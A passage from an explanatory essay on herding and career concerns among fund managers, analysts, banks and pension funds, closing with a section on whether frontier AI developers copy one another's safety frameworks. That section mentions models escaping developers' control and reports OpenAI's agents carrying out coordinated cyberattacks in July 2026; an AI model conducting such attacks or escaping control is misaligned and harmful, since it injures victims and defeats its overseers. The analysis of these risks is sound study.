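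Funds with the same style tend to buy the same kinds of share, so Jiang and Verardo first adjusted for each share's recent return, the company's size and its book value relative to its market price. The resulting number works roughly like a correlation, positive if the fund follows the crowd and negative if it trades against it. They averaged this number over the fund's history, giving the latest quarter full weight, the one before it half, the one before that a third, and so on.

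The average score was 0.024, a link so weak that it would account for less than 0.1% of the variation in a fund's trades. Even the tenth of funds that followed most closely averaged 0.15, or about 2% of the variation, and more than a quarter of funds had negative scores. So most American share funds did not follow the previous quarter's crowd much, although the measure would miss a manager who copied others within weeks.

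Jiang and Verardo focused more on differences between funds. The tenth of funds that followed the crowd most earned 2.28 points a year less than the tenth that traded against it most. After adjustment for various kinds of risk, the gap was between 1.68 and 2.52 points. By one standard adjustment, the gap came mainly from the followers' poor returns. After fees, they lagged the market by about 1.7 points a year, while the funds that went against the crowd roughly matched it.

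Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the gap shrank but was still there two years after Jiang and Verardo had sorted the funds. To check whether followers did worse because crowds push prices too high and the prices later fall back, rather than because they lacked skill, Jiang and Verardo looked only at shares that institutions weren't trading heavily. The shares most favoured by funds that went against the crowd still beat those favoured by followers, by 0.38 points a month after adjusting for risk. Unlike the followers' trades, the trades of funds that went against the crowd also predicted what other institutions would buy next.

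All of this suggests that followers are less skilled, but it doesn't show that they follow to protect their reputations. A manager who knows he has poor information may sensibly copy people who know more, as in a cascade. His clients might do even worse if he relied on his own judgement.

To study careers, Jiang and Verardo looked at the roughly 40% of funds that had a single manager and counted a termination when the manager lost the fund and disappeared from the data. Among less experienced managers, those who traded most against the crowd had a 7.4% chance of termination in a quarter, compared with 5.1% for those who followed it most closely. Among more experienced managers the figures were 4.4% and 4.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

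These figures account for the fund's past returns, so companies seem to have been keener to keep the inexperienced managers who would, on average, go on to do worse. That is hard to explain if employers judge skill well. However, a talented manager who goes against the crowd is also the most likely to get a hedge fund offer, and he would disappear from the data too. Chevalier and Ellison tried to separate good departures from bad ones, which this count cannot do.

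Less experienced managers also followed the crowd slightly more. A manager with one standard deviation less experience than average scored about 0.0014 higher on the measure of crowd-following, on which funds typically differ by about 0.07. Managers' incentive not to stand out appears much larger than their response to it.

The performance gap between followers and non-followers was larger where career concerns should be stronger. Jiang and Verardo divided managers into three groups by experience, and funds into four groups by their tendency to follow.

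| | Least experienced third | Most experienced third |
|---|---|---|
| Gap by years in the industry | 2.2 points a year | 1.2 points a year |
| Gap by years at the present fund | 2.6 points a year | 0.5 points a year |

Their explanation is that a newcomer has no long record to show. A skilled newcomer can prove his ability by going against the crowd, and an unskilled one can hide his lack of it by following. Whether a newcomer follows the crowd therefore reveals a lot about his skill. A veteran's record already shows how good he is, so he has less need for either tactic.

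The figures fit this explanation better when experience means time at the present fund. The difference between 2.2 and 1.2 could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 2.6 and 0.5 probably isn't. This might mean that the important factor is how well the current employer knows the manager, but a manager who has lasted years at one fund is also unlikely to be among the worst.

### Analysts and the consensus

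Security analysts at brokerage houses forecast companies' earnings and recommend shares. They provide a cleaner test of copying than fund managers in two respects. Companies soon report their actual earnings, so researchers can compare analysts who were equally accurate but strayed from the consensus by different amounts. Analysts also haven't promised clients a particular style of portfolio.

*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000), the published version of the analyst study from the previous section, reports that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, the inexperienced were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus. They stayed nearer the consensus and revised their forecasts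 more often. As with fund managers, a simple cascade can't explain the penalty for boldness.

Even so, employers don't punish every kind of departure from the consensus. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers than equally accurate colleagues. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, during the stock market mania and when analysts covered shares that their own brokerage house had underwritten or helped to sell to investors. A brokerage house makes money when people buy shares, so it has a reason to favor optimism. An analyst who wants to keep his job may therefore be better off above the consensus than at it. A test that measures only distance from the consensus mixes this reward with any penalty for standing out.

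Researchers also disagree on whether analysts herd in the strict sense of setting aside what they privately know. Suppose the consensus forecast for a company is earnings of $1.00 a share, and an analyst's own research points to $1.20. If the two are equally reliable, he should forecast $1.10. An analyst who is afraid to stand out might say $1.04, and an overconfident one $1.16. Over many forecasts, actual earnings would tend to land further from the consensus than the timid analyst's forecasts, and closer to it than the overconfident analyst's. Researchers can therefore detect either error without seeing the private research.

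Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts on average gave their private information too much weight, which is the opposite of herding, particularly when their forecasts were more favourable than the consensus. Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd*, studied recommendations and concluded that analysts do herd. Share prices moved more when an analyst changed a recommendation away from the consensus than towards it, as one would expect if investors thought that analysts herd and so learned little from a move towards the consensus.

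Both results could be true, because cascades need a small number of options. An earnings forecast can be any number, while a recommendation is a choice among a few labels such as "buy" or "hold". But the price test shows only that analysts' moves towards the consensus contain less news. That could be because analysts fear for their careers, are learning from colleagues, or have all read the same company report.

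The studies of age and experience show that younger people stay closer to the consensus than older people do. Given Chen and Jiang's result, both groups could still be exaggerating their differences from the consensus, the young less so. Career concerns might then improve young analysts' forecasts by restraining overconfidence.

The comparison of bold and herding forecasts doesn't favour that reading. Clement and Tse (2005) found that bold forecasts were more accurate, and that analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience, worked for a larger brokerage house or followed fewer industries. This supports a link between boldness and ability, but a cascade could produce the same pattern. Jiang and Verardo similarly found that funds that followed others did worse.

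### Rank and risk

Career concerns may also affect managers differently depending on their rank. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2011) combines clients, fund companies and managers in one model and tests it on a large sample of fund managers. In the model, a manager far ahead of his peers can take more risk relative to them because he is unlikely to be fired, while one far behind is likely to be fired anyway, and a gamble may save him. Those in the middle stay closest to their peers.

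The data showed this U shape. It was stronger among younger managers, who are more likely to lose their jobs, and weaker in large fund families. Shared news doesn't easily explain the pattern, because it should not affect managers differently according to their past rank. A cascade doesn't predict it either. But a contest for clients' money could produce a similar pattern without any fear of dismissal, because trailing managers gamble in such contests too. The stronger effect among younger managers supports the dismissal explanation, though they may also have more to gain from attracting clients early.

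The shape isn't settled. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton found that funds at both the top and the bottom cut their volatility late in the year by more than funds in the middle did, which is nearly the reverse. The studies don't measure quite the same thing, though, because a fund that moves into cash can become both less volatile and less like its peers. Results might also differ because managers' incentives do. Kempf and colleagues (2009) found that managers who were losing at mid-year cut risk by more than the winners did when fear of dismissal was the stronger incentive, but raised it by more when pay was.

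Financial analysts also behave like contestants. Yin and Zhang's *Tournaments of Financial Analysts* treated them as competing for a place in the "All-star" ranking and against colleagues at their own firm. In data from 1991 to 2007, analysts who were behind partway through were more likely than those ahead to make bolder forecasts afterward. The effect was stronger near the end of the contest and among inexperienced analysts. Inexperienced people may therefore be the most conventional on average but also the quickest to abandon convention when they are losing. Studies that compare only the average behavior of young and old people would miss this.

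### Changing the judge

Young and old people differ in generation, savings and perhaps temperament, as well as in how well employers know them. A stronger test would follow the same people before and after a change in who judges them.

*Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports that analysts herded strongly in their earnings forecasts after changing employer. An analyst's temperament and generation don't change when he moves, so neither is a likely cause. The study suggests that he may be responding to an unfamiliar workplace. His new employer knows little about him, which fits the reputation argument, but he has also lost his old colleagues and sources, so he may have good reason to rely on other people's forecasts. Overall, the herding had no significant effect on accuracy. If analysts were suppressing valuable information to protect themselves, their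 forecasts would probably get worse.

Temperament does matter when careers are not at stake. In an experiment, Christoffersen and colleagues found that people with less tolerance for risk made less bold forecasts that stayed near the consensus. They attributed this at least partly to cognitive biases and an intuitive reaction to uncertainty. A cautious person may therefore copy others without calculating what an employer will think. Caution doesn't easily explain the difference between young and old fund managers, since people generally become less willing to take risks as they age. It could explain some differences between managers of the same age, if cautious people also tend to avoid dismissal for other reasons.

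A more direct experiment on reputational herding would give all participants the same information and pay some for accuracy and others according to an observer's opinion of their skill. If the second group copied more, neither temperament nor better-informed predecessors could explain the difference.

Pension rules offer a way to study this outside the laboratory. In 2021 Australia began an annual performance test of default pension products. The regulator compares each product's return over several years with that of market indices weighted to match the product's mix of shares, bonds and other assets. A product that trails by half a percentage point a year or more fails, and a product that fails twice in a row can't take new members.

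Suppose the test covers eight years, and a manager's ideas add 0.3 points a year on average but make her return differ from the indices by a typical 1.5 points in any one year. She has about a 7% chance of failing. If she gives up her ideas and stays within a typical 0.5 points of the indices, she adds nothing, but her chance of failing falls to about 0.2%. The rule therefore gives her a strong reason to follow the indices, even though her members would be better off if she didn't.

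This isn't quite the behaviour Keynes described. The benchmark adjusts to each product's mix of assets, so two funds can choose very different mixes without either being more likely to fail. The test discourages differences within each type of asset, such as an unusual choice of shares. Funds have complained that it discourages them from holding assets that the indices track badly, though they would benefit from an easier test. Comparing products near the threshold with products well above it, before and after 2021, would be more convincing than the complaints, because managers in both groups see the same news but only those near the threshold have much to fear from a small difference from the benchmark.

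In 2024, British regulators proposed value-for-money rules for workplace pensions that come closer to the theory, because pension providers would have to compare their default funds with rivals' funds. A fund that did as badly as its rivals could then look acceptable. Under the Australian test, which compares funds with indices, all the funds would fail if they all trailed the indices.

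## Do similar choices make rare losses strike a whole industry?

The young fund managers Chevalier and Ellison studied kept a little closer to the typical portfolio than older managers did. That may have cost their clients money, but it threatened nobody else. Copying could produce the disaster Rajan worried about only if managers copied one another in taking risks large enough to ruin a firm, and still held them when the loss arrived.

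### Pay gaps and shared risk

Nguyen, Suardi and Zhao (2025), in *Industry Tournament Incentives and the U.S. Financial Systemic Risk*, studied American financial firms from 1992 to 2021 to see whether competition among chief executives is linked to the danger their firms pose to the financial system. They measured the gap between each chief executive's pay and that of the second-highest-paid chief executive among firms of similar size in the same industry. A wider gap means a chief executive has more to gain by outperforming her rivals and moving up. Coles, Li and Wang (2018), in *Industry Tournament Incentives*, had already used a similar gap across many industries and found that firms with wider gaps perform better and take more risk.

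Nguyen and colleagues measured a firm's contribution to systemic risk by comparing the financial system's potential losses when the firm is in distress with those when it is doing normally. Suppose the system has a 5% chance of losing more than 4% in a week when a bank is doing normally, and a 5% chance of losing more than 6% when the bank is in distress. The bank's contribution is then 2 percentage points. Firms with a pay gap one standard deviation wider had contributions higher by 36% of the average, or about 0.7 points if the average were 2. With a 1% chance in place of the 5%, the difference was 49% of the average.

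Part of this link came through each firm's own risk. Firms with wider gaps had more volatile shares and a greater risk of a crash, and trouble at one financial firm can spread to others. These firms also had shares that moved more closely with the rest of the industry, earned more from business other than lending, and kept a smaller capital buffer. Nguyen and colleagues group these last three under correlated activities and estimate that they account for 30 to 50% of the total effect.

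This is the best statistical evidence that competition among managers makes firms' losses coincide, and it fits the earlier point that people trying to stand out can end up taking the same risks. But a bank with little capital is fragile whatever its rivals do, so the share due to similarity alone is probably smaller than 30 to 50%. Boards also set executives' pay, and a board that wants a riskier bank may design that pay to encourage risk.

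Pay can encourage managers to take similar risks even when it doesn't rank them against their peers. Share options, for example, are worth more when the share price is volatile. *Executive stock options and systemic risk* (Armstrong, Nicoletti and Zhou, 2021) found that banks whose executives gained more from volatility held less capital, relied more on lenders who can withdraw quickly, and invested in a way that amplified booms. Each bank could have done this without looking at the others. According to a 2022 summary under the same title on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, such contracts also strengthen a bank's incentive to take more risk when another bank does. That effect was a reason to expect these findings, but the findings don't prove it exists.

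### What happens to prices

If managers buy a share because they have good information, its price should rise and stay up. If they buy it because others did, they may push its price above what the share is worth, and the price should eventually fall back.

Over short periods, the evidence suggests that herding reflects good information. In several studies, shares that institutions bought heavily in one quarter did better over the next six months to a year than shares they sold heavily. Economists took this to mean that herding steadies prices by moving them towards their proper level sooner.

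Dasgupta, Prat and Verardo (2011), in *Institutional Trade Persistence and Long-Term Equity Returns*, looked further ahead. They used the holdings of American institutions (about 1,130 in an average quarter) from 1983 to 2004 to count how many quarters in a row institutions as a group had bought or sold each share. After about two years, the shares that institutions had sold for three to five quarters in a row did better than the shares they had bought for as long. For runs of three quarters, the gap was 0.15 to 0.22 percentage points a month (roughly 2 to 2.5 points a year) after adjusting for risk or type of company. The gap was larger between 1994 and 2004, when institutions owned more of the market, and on average too small to detect before that.

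Dasgupta, Prat and Verardo (2010), in *The Price Impact of Institutional Herding*, explain both parts of the pattern by the reputational motive described earlier. It makes managers reluctant to sell what others have been buying and willing to overpay for it. The next trader is probably another manager who won't sell, so the price tends to rise again in the short run. It falls when the share's true value becomes known.

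Other explanations also fit the data. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that institutions may act on stale information or trade against company insiders who know more. Clients moving money in and out is a less likely cause, because the pattern held when mutual funds and similar institutions were excluded.

The damage is also mild. The reversals were concentrated in companies that would rank in the smallest third on the New York Stock Exchange, although these made up at least 18% of institutions' holdings. Losing 2 points a year on part of a portfolio is bad for clients, but it's far from a rare disaster. Jean-Claude Trichet, then governor of the Bank of France, feared worse. He said in 2001 that some operators thought it "better to be wrong along with everybody else", and that following trends could lead to vicious circles of falling prices and forced sales. Average returns over many shares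 and years can't test this, because forced sales happen in a few bad weeks.

### The technology boom

The boom in technology shares that ended in March 2000 is a well-documented case of professional investors holding overpriced shares at the same time. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) examines the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales. These shares quadrupled in price in about two years and had lost more than half of that gain by the end of 2000.

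Brunnermeier and Nagel examined the quarterly filings of 53 hedge fund managers, who are free to bet against shares they think overpriced. Most instead bet on technology shares. In the third quarter of 1999 alone, they raised these shares from 16% to 29% of their share portfolios. At the peak in March 2000 the figure was 31%, compared with 21% for the whole market. The filings leave out short positions, which gain when a share falls, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also used the funds' returns to infer how they used such positions. The funds used them mainly to offset their exposure to the market as a whole, not to technology shares.

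The managers don't seem to have been fooled. Their combined stake in the average technology company was largest, at 0.54%, one quarter before the company's share price peaked. It had dropped to 0.40% by the end of the peak quarter and kept falling. Technology shares that hedge funds held beat comparable shares by about 4.5 percentage points in the following quarter, though luck could be part of this, since the data cover only twelve quarters. It helped that technology shares peaked at different times. Of the 1,019 that peaked in 1999 or 2000, only 285 peaked in the first quarter of 2000, so a manager could sell a share that was about to fall and buy one that was still rising.

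So these managers made similar choices as prices rose but avoided much of the loss when they fell, and other investors bore more of it. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *When it's Rational to Buy Irrationally Priced Stocks*, Nagel blames unsophisticated investors, whose buying was predictable enough for hedge funds to exploit. The episode resembles Sato's contest, in which each manager hopes to sell just before the crash, except that many of these managers succeeded.

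Staying out of technology shares was more dangerous than buying them. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management held almost none in 1999, while George Soros's firm raised its holding from under 20% to about 60% of its share portfolio in a single quarter. Investors put new money into Soros's main fund. They withdrew about a quarter of the assets in one of Tiger's funds in the last three months of 1999, even though Tiger had doubled the notice it required for withdrawals from three months to six. Robertson announced in March 2000 that he was closing Tiger, just as technology shares began to fall. Soros's fund also lost clients when the shares fell, but it survived.

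Tony Dye was the best-known British manager to stay out. He was chief investment officer of Phillips & Drew, a pension fund manager owned by the Swiss bank UBS. According to an obituary reproduced in Mispricing's *Tony Dye* (2008), he argued in 1996, when the FTSE 100 index was at 4,000, that British shares were overvalued, and he moved about £7 billion of clients' money out of the stock market. Shares kept rising, and by 1999 the firm ranked 66th in a table of 67 institutional fund managers and had lost clients such as Marks & Spencer.

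On 2 March 2000, CNNfn's *UBS revamps asset arm* (2000) reported that Dye would step down and was "officially retiring". The Nasdaq peaked about a week later. The Independent's *Tony Dye* (2008) instead puts his exit in February and calls it a sacking. According to Marshall's *Cold comfort for Dr Doom*, his bosses at UBS firmly denied that they had eased him out. Dye told Coggan (2005), in *Tony Dye*, that it was "partly voluntary, and partly I was pushed out".

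When Dye left, the index stood at about 6,400, 60% above its level when he first gave his warning. Shares then lost about half their value over three years, which would take the index to about 3,200, below its level at his first warning. A patient client would have been glad of the cash, but anyone who judged him after four years would have seen only the 60% rise. Verdin (2002), in *Dot.com doomsters see more share falls*, quotes another British investment manager, Alastair Ross Goobey, who called Dye's stance an "appalling" business decision and said that a manager should "never bet the farm on one view". The objection is fair, because Phillips & Drew had staked its clients' returns on one opinion about the whole market, and an employer could reasonably dislike the size of the bet without minding that it was unusual. Dye answered that he had merely bought solid companies and avoided stupidly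 priced ones.

The argument about clients' money fits these cases better than its rivals do. Robertson had an established reputation and owned his firm, but withdrawals still put him out of business. UBS doesn't seem to have decided that Dye's view was foolish, because Phillips & Drew kept to his approach after he left and then reported top-ranking results. UBS may have been unable to bear losing clients.

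Fear of standing out explains the buyers' behavior less well. In *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, Greenwood and Nagel found that around the peak, mutual funds with younger managers held more technology shares, relative to their style benchmarks, than funds with older managers. If the younger managers had been staying near the benchmark to protect their careers, their holdings should have been closer to it. Greenwood and Nagel attribute the difference to inexperience, since only the younger managers chased recent trends. Competition for new clients would also explain it.

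The crash hurt investors badly but brought down few fund management companies, because clients bear most of the losses. Banks take risks on their own account with borrowed money, so a similar mistake by banks does more damage.

### Mortgage securities before 2007

In mid-2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, said that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans to private-equity firms that were buying companies, as Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010) notes, quoting the *Wall Street Journal*. People who quote the remark often mistake it for a confession about mortgages.

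When the official US inquiry into the crisis asked him about the remark in April 2010, Prince said that Citigroup might have lost market share or important employees if it had pulled back from the bets that so many others were making. The inquiry's vice chairman compared him to a lemming. Prince's explanation resembles Rajan's prediction about fund managers, with a cautious bank losing staff and customers much as a lagging fund loses clients. He did not mention anyone's opinion of his own ability.

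In American Banker's *No One Was Sleeping as Citi Slipped*, he explains the mortgage losses differently, blaming the rating agencies and products too complicated for anyone to understand. Foley (2010) reports in *Citigroup bosses under fire for role in credit meltdown* that Citigroup's former bosses also told the inquiry that the board had not known about the bank's tens of billions of dollars of mortgage derivatives. If so, the board can't have chosen that position to keep up with rivals, although people lower down may have. Many banks relied on the same ratings, so an error in the ratings would have hit them all, whether or not anyone was copying.

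Testimony of this kind deserves some suspicion, since everyone involved had a reason to prefer the explanation that nobody could have known. Robert Rubin, a senior figure at the bank, said he had been out of the loop for most of its decisions. But Prince had told the inquiry's investigators a few weeks earlier that the two talked three or four times a day when both were in the office (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, *Charles Prince*, 2010).

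Several smaller German banks made a similar bet. IKB, which lent to medium-sized companies, and some of the Landesbanken, regional banks with public owners, set up separate companies to buy American mortgage securities. These companies used short-term loans to buy long-term securities, and the banks promised to lend to them if other lenders stopped. A company that borrows 100 at 5% and earns 5.4% on its securities brings its bank about 0.4 a year. If lenders then refuse to renew their loans and the securities have dropped by 15%, the bank loses more than 37 years of that income at once. Because the companies held similar securities and borrowed from the same kind of lender, trouble at one made lenders wary of the others.

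The pattern matches Acharya and Yorulmazer's prediction that banks expecting a joint rescue will choose the same risks. But IKB was one of the first banks to get into trouble, in the summer of 2007, and the German authorities arranged a rescue anyway. A banker who expects help even if his bank fails alone has a reason to gamble, but no special reason to take the same gambles as other banks. The same applies to the Landesbanken, whose public owners had guaranteed their new debts until 2005.

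Common rules seem at least as important. At the time, banks needed little or no capital against short-term promises to lend to such companies, and top ratings reassured anyone who checked. Any bank with cheap funding and few good borrowers at home could have come up with the same scheme on its own. Some probably did, and others probably heard about it from the investment banks that sold the securities.

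### British pension funds in September 2022

A group of British pension funds that barely competed with one another came close to failing together in September 2022. The funds owed pensions that employers had promised staff based on their salary. These payments stretch over decades, and the promises become more expensive to meet when long-term interest rates fall. To protect themselves, many funds used "liability-driven investment", which means holding assets that gain value when rates fall, usually long-term government bonds. They often borrowed against the bonds to buy more.

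Suppose a pension fund puts in £100, borrows £200 and buys £300 of bonds that pay a single sum in 20 years. If the interest rate on such bonds rises from 3.5% to 4.5%, the bonds fall to about £248, and the fund's own stake to about £48. To get back to £3 of bonds for each £1 of its own, the fund must find about £35 in cash or sell about £105 of bonds, more than two-fifths of its holding. The fund is short of cash but not poorer overall, because the value of the pensions it owes has also fallen.

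After the British government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September, long-term rates rose by more than a percentage point within days. Many funds needed cash at the same time, so they sold bonds, which pushed prices down and left them needing more cash. The Bank of England began buying bonds on 28 September and bought about £19 billion worth over the next two and a half weeks.

Career concerns explain this case poorly. Trustees run these pension funds, often part-time, and nobody ranks them against one another or hires them away to better jobs. They must take professional advice, and a few consultancies advised a large share of the funds. A few asset managers ran most of the borrowing. Accounting rules also put a fund's shortfall on the employer's balance sheet, so employers wanted it to stay steady, and each fund had the same good reason to make the same choice.

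Career concerns may still have influenced the earlier decisions. Consultants can easily defend recommending what other consultants recommend, and trustees can easily defend following that advice. An asset manager who kept a much larger cash reserve would also have tied up more of his clients' money than his rivals did. But the advice would have been sensible for a single fund acting alone, so its popularity doesn't show that anyone hid doubts about it. The danger came from the total amount of borrowing, which no adviser was responsible for.

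Central banks have continued to worry about crowded positions in government bonds, now mostly those of hedge funds. In 2025 the Bank of England warned that a small number of funds accounted for most of the hedge fund borrowing against British bonds. The Federal Reserve reported that year that hedge funds' borrowing was close to its highest level in at least a decade and concentrated in the largest funds. In April 2025, when new American tariffs shook the markets, hedge funds rushed to abandon a popular bet on the price of US government bonds relative to interest-rate swaps, which added to the fall in bond prices. These funds can see the same small price differences, and banks will lend cheaply to all of them against government bonds, so they could crowd together without copying one another and still all have to sell at once.

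### Careers after a shared loss

Dye and Robertson illustrate what Keynes said about dissenters. Good evidence about people who are wrong together is harder to find. Dye's obituary in Mispricing claims that the hundreds of fund managers who had followed the herd kept their jobs, but this is a journalist's impression, not a count. Chevalier and Ellison's figures come from the early 1990s, when managers had no crash to share.

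A manager may escape blame for a shared loss if clients asked for the risk. Nick Evans took over a British internet fund in August 2000 as prices were falling, and the next year its units fell to little more than a tenth of their peak price. He told Verdin that he had held slightly more cash than before but had to remember that people had bought the fund because they wanted internet shares.

Chief executives had less protection. Prince resigned in late 2007 as Citigroup's losses mounted, and the heads of Merrill Lynch and IKB also left that year. Other banks soon had similar losses, but in 2007 these firms' losses stood out. A shared loss may protect managers only if the firms' losses become visible at about the same time, and it may protect them less when the loss threatens the firm.

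We also remember dissenters selectively. Dye is remembered as having been right because the market fell within weeks of his departure. Jeff Vinik, who had also turned cautious, left the Magellan fund with almost four years of the boom still to come. Other managers must have avoided booms that never ended in a crash, but they get little attention. Without knowing how many there were, we can't say whether employers punish good judgement or mostly poor results.

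### What evidence would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would come from tracking every manager employed before a crash, not only those who became famous. Researchers could compare managers who lost the same amount, some alone and some alongside their peers, and count how many were still employed one and five years later. If Keynes was right, those who lost money alongside their peers should have kept their jobs noticeably more often, even after accounting for their firms' finances.

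Finding the cause of similar choices is harder. *Impact of Increased Regulatory Focus on CEO Pay and Bank Risk* (Palia, 2025) quotes three leading scholars of executive pay, who warn that it is "extraordinarily difficult" to identify the effects of pay contracts because almost nothing makes those contracts vary at random. A change in who judges managers would give researchers a better chance to find the cause. If the Australian pension test made the holdings of funds near its threshold more alike, researchers could check whether those funds also lost more at the same time in the next crash.

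Such a study would have to measure how firms fare in a crash, and crashes are rare. Thirty years contain about 1,560 weeks, so the worst 1% is about 16 weeks, most of them probably from the same one or two crises. Regulators could do better by collecting each firm's positions, borrowing and cash reserves before a crisis, and working out how much the firms would have to sell in total if prices fell by a given amount. British regulators could have done this for pension funds before September 2022 if they had had the data.

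That would show that firms shared a risk, but not why. The best evidence of why may be what people wrote before the loss. If bankers' emails and committee minutes from 2006 show that they doubted mortgage securities but carried on because rivals were doing so, then copying mattered. Copying probably didn't matter if nobody recorded a doubt because everyone trusted the same ratings.

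## Do frontier AI developers copy one another?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (which Elon Musk founded). Some developers publish the circumstances in which a rival's behaviour would change their own, whereas researchers have to search old emails and minutes to learn whether bankers carried on because their rivals did.

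These statements appear in safety frameworks, which are developers' policies on which model capabilities will trigger which safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, examined the frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what rivals' released models already pose. A developer could use this idea to weaken its safeguards because a rival's are weak.

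### How the clauses spread

| Date | Developer | What the framework allows |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Loosening its own limits in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Lowering safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Making its own safeguards depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
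| February 2025 | Meta | Treating a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without it |
| February 2025 | Microsoft, Amazon | Counting only the dangerous help a model gives beyond what existing tools offer |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adjusting safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, while staying more protective than the rival |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Lowering security if equally capable public models have weaker security (the February sentence is gone) |

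OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, and Google DeepMind's, from 2024, contained nothing of the kind. Five companies adopted some version of the idea within about six months of Anthropic's October 2024 revision, the order we would expect if they were copying.

The dates have another explanation, though. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many developers promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four appeared that month. The idea is also older than the frameworks, since European transport rules already required new systems to be at least as safe as existing ones. And Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with available tools, including search engines and freely downloadable models, which is quite different from matching a rival's safeguards.

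The wording of the frameworks is better evidence than the dates. Anthropic argued that it would add little risk if another developer had already created the danger. OpenAI argued that a careless rival would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. All three think caution does less good when one company practises it alone, much as Chari and Phelan's cautious bank gained nothing by splitting its loans when every other bank lent in New York. But the developers were writing about public safety, whereas the bank was concerned with its own profits. Williams and colleagues suspect that developers also fear falling behind, but no framework gives that as a reason.

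Whether a lone developer's caution is pointless depends on the danger. A terrorist who can already get help from one model gains little from a second, provided he knows about the first, can switch to it easily and gains nothing by combining the two. Accidents, however, increase with the number of users. If a flaw harms one user in 100,000 each year, it harms 100 people a year at a careless developer with 10 million users. If a rival with 90 million users drops its safeguard against the same flaw, the total rises to 1,000. The danger of losing control also increases with the number of risky models. If each has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2% with two models and nearly 10% with ten.

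Developers can also misjudge one another, because they know little about rivals' unpublished safeguards. Suppose two developers both have safeguards worth 8 out of 10, and each underestimates the other's by one point. If each matches its estimate of the other, one drops to 7, and the other sees that as a 6 and drops to 6. Both keep lowering their safeguards, although neither meant to be less careful than its rival. OpenAI's rule of staying more protective than the other developer would prevent this if the margin were at least as large as the underestimate.

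According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leading fund managers studied by Chen, Hughson and Stoughton behaved similarly, cutting their risk more the further ahead they were. A company that reasons this way is worried about being overtaken, not about looking foolish.

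### Everyone working on the same thing

Yann LeCun's complaint is closer to herding as economists define it. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for computing and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in November 2025, told *The New York Times* in January 2026 that a "herd effect" obliges everyone in Silicon Valley to work on the same thing and leaves little room for approaches that may be more promising in the long run. DT Next reprinted the interview as *An AI pioneer warns the tech 'herd'*.

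"The same thing" meant large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text and underlie ChatGPT and its competitors. He argued that they will never reach human-level intelligence, because they learn only from digital data, don't understand the physical world and can't plan. He also argued that their mistakes accumulate in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

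Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals AI, a company that tracks AI models' performance, replied that a system can now try many options before answering. If the system always notices a mistake and gets one fresh attempt, each step fails once in 10,000 times, and the chance of completing the task rises to 99%. LeCun's claim that these systems "absolutely cannot" plan is also hard to reconcile with the coordinated cyberattacks that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026.

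But even if LeCun is right about the technology, the companies may be making the same mistake for the same reasons. To show that the companies herd, he would need evidence that some of them privately doubt the approach and follow it anyway. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, agrees with LeCun that current methods don't lead to true intelligence. But he adds that these methods are increasingly useful in lucrative work such as programming, and that LeCun's alternatives are unproven. A company that shared Kambhampati's doubts would still have a good reason to build language models.

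The history of Meta, where LeCun worked, supports him better. In 2025 outside researchers criticised Meta's Llama 4 model and accused the company of misrepresenting how powerful it was. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by spending billions of dollars on a new laboratory devoted to "superintelligence". Six months later LeCun, the best-known advocate of a different approach, left the company. In a contest for first place, a company that has fallen behind should be more willing to gamble on something its rivals aren't trying, but Zuckerberg spent heavily on the goal they were already pursuing. That looks like herding, although he may have thought LeCun's methods were too far from producing results.

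Meta also seems to be moving away from publishing its models for anyone to use, which it kept doing after several other companies had cut back. It appears to be becoming more secretive, as those companies did, at least partly to gain an edge over rivals, though worry about dangerous uses also seems to be a reason.

LeCun has an interest in the argument, since he now runs a start-up, AMI Labs, that is developing the alternative.

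### A race in which nobody copies

Companies can end up making the same choice because each is trying to beat the others. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two developers deciding when to release an AI model that might be unsafe. Each can release it now or spend a period testing it. An early release shows whether the model is safe, and if it isn't, the developer withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. Testing never flags a safe model as unsafe, but it may miss a danger.

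The choice depends mainly on how much of the market an early developer keeps once its rival arrives. Choi and colleagues suggest that it might keep more than half because users' questions and corrections help improve its model, better models help it build the next ones faster, and customers find it costly to switch. They acknowledge that others think the advantage from user data may be small where learning soon levels off.

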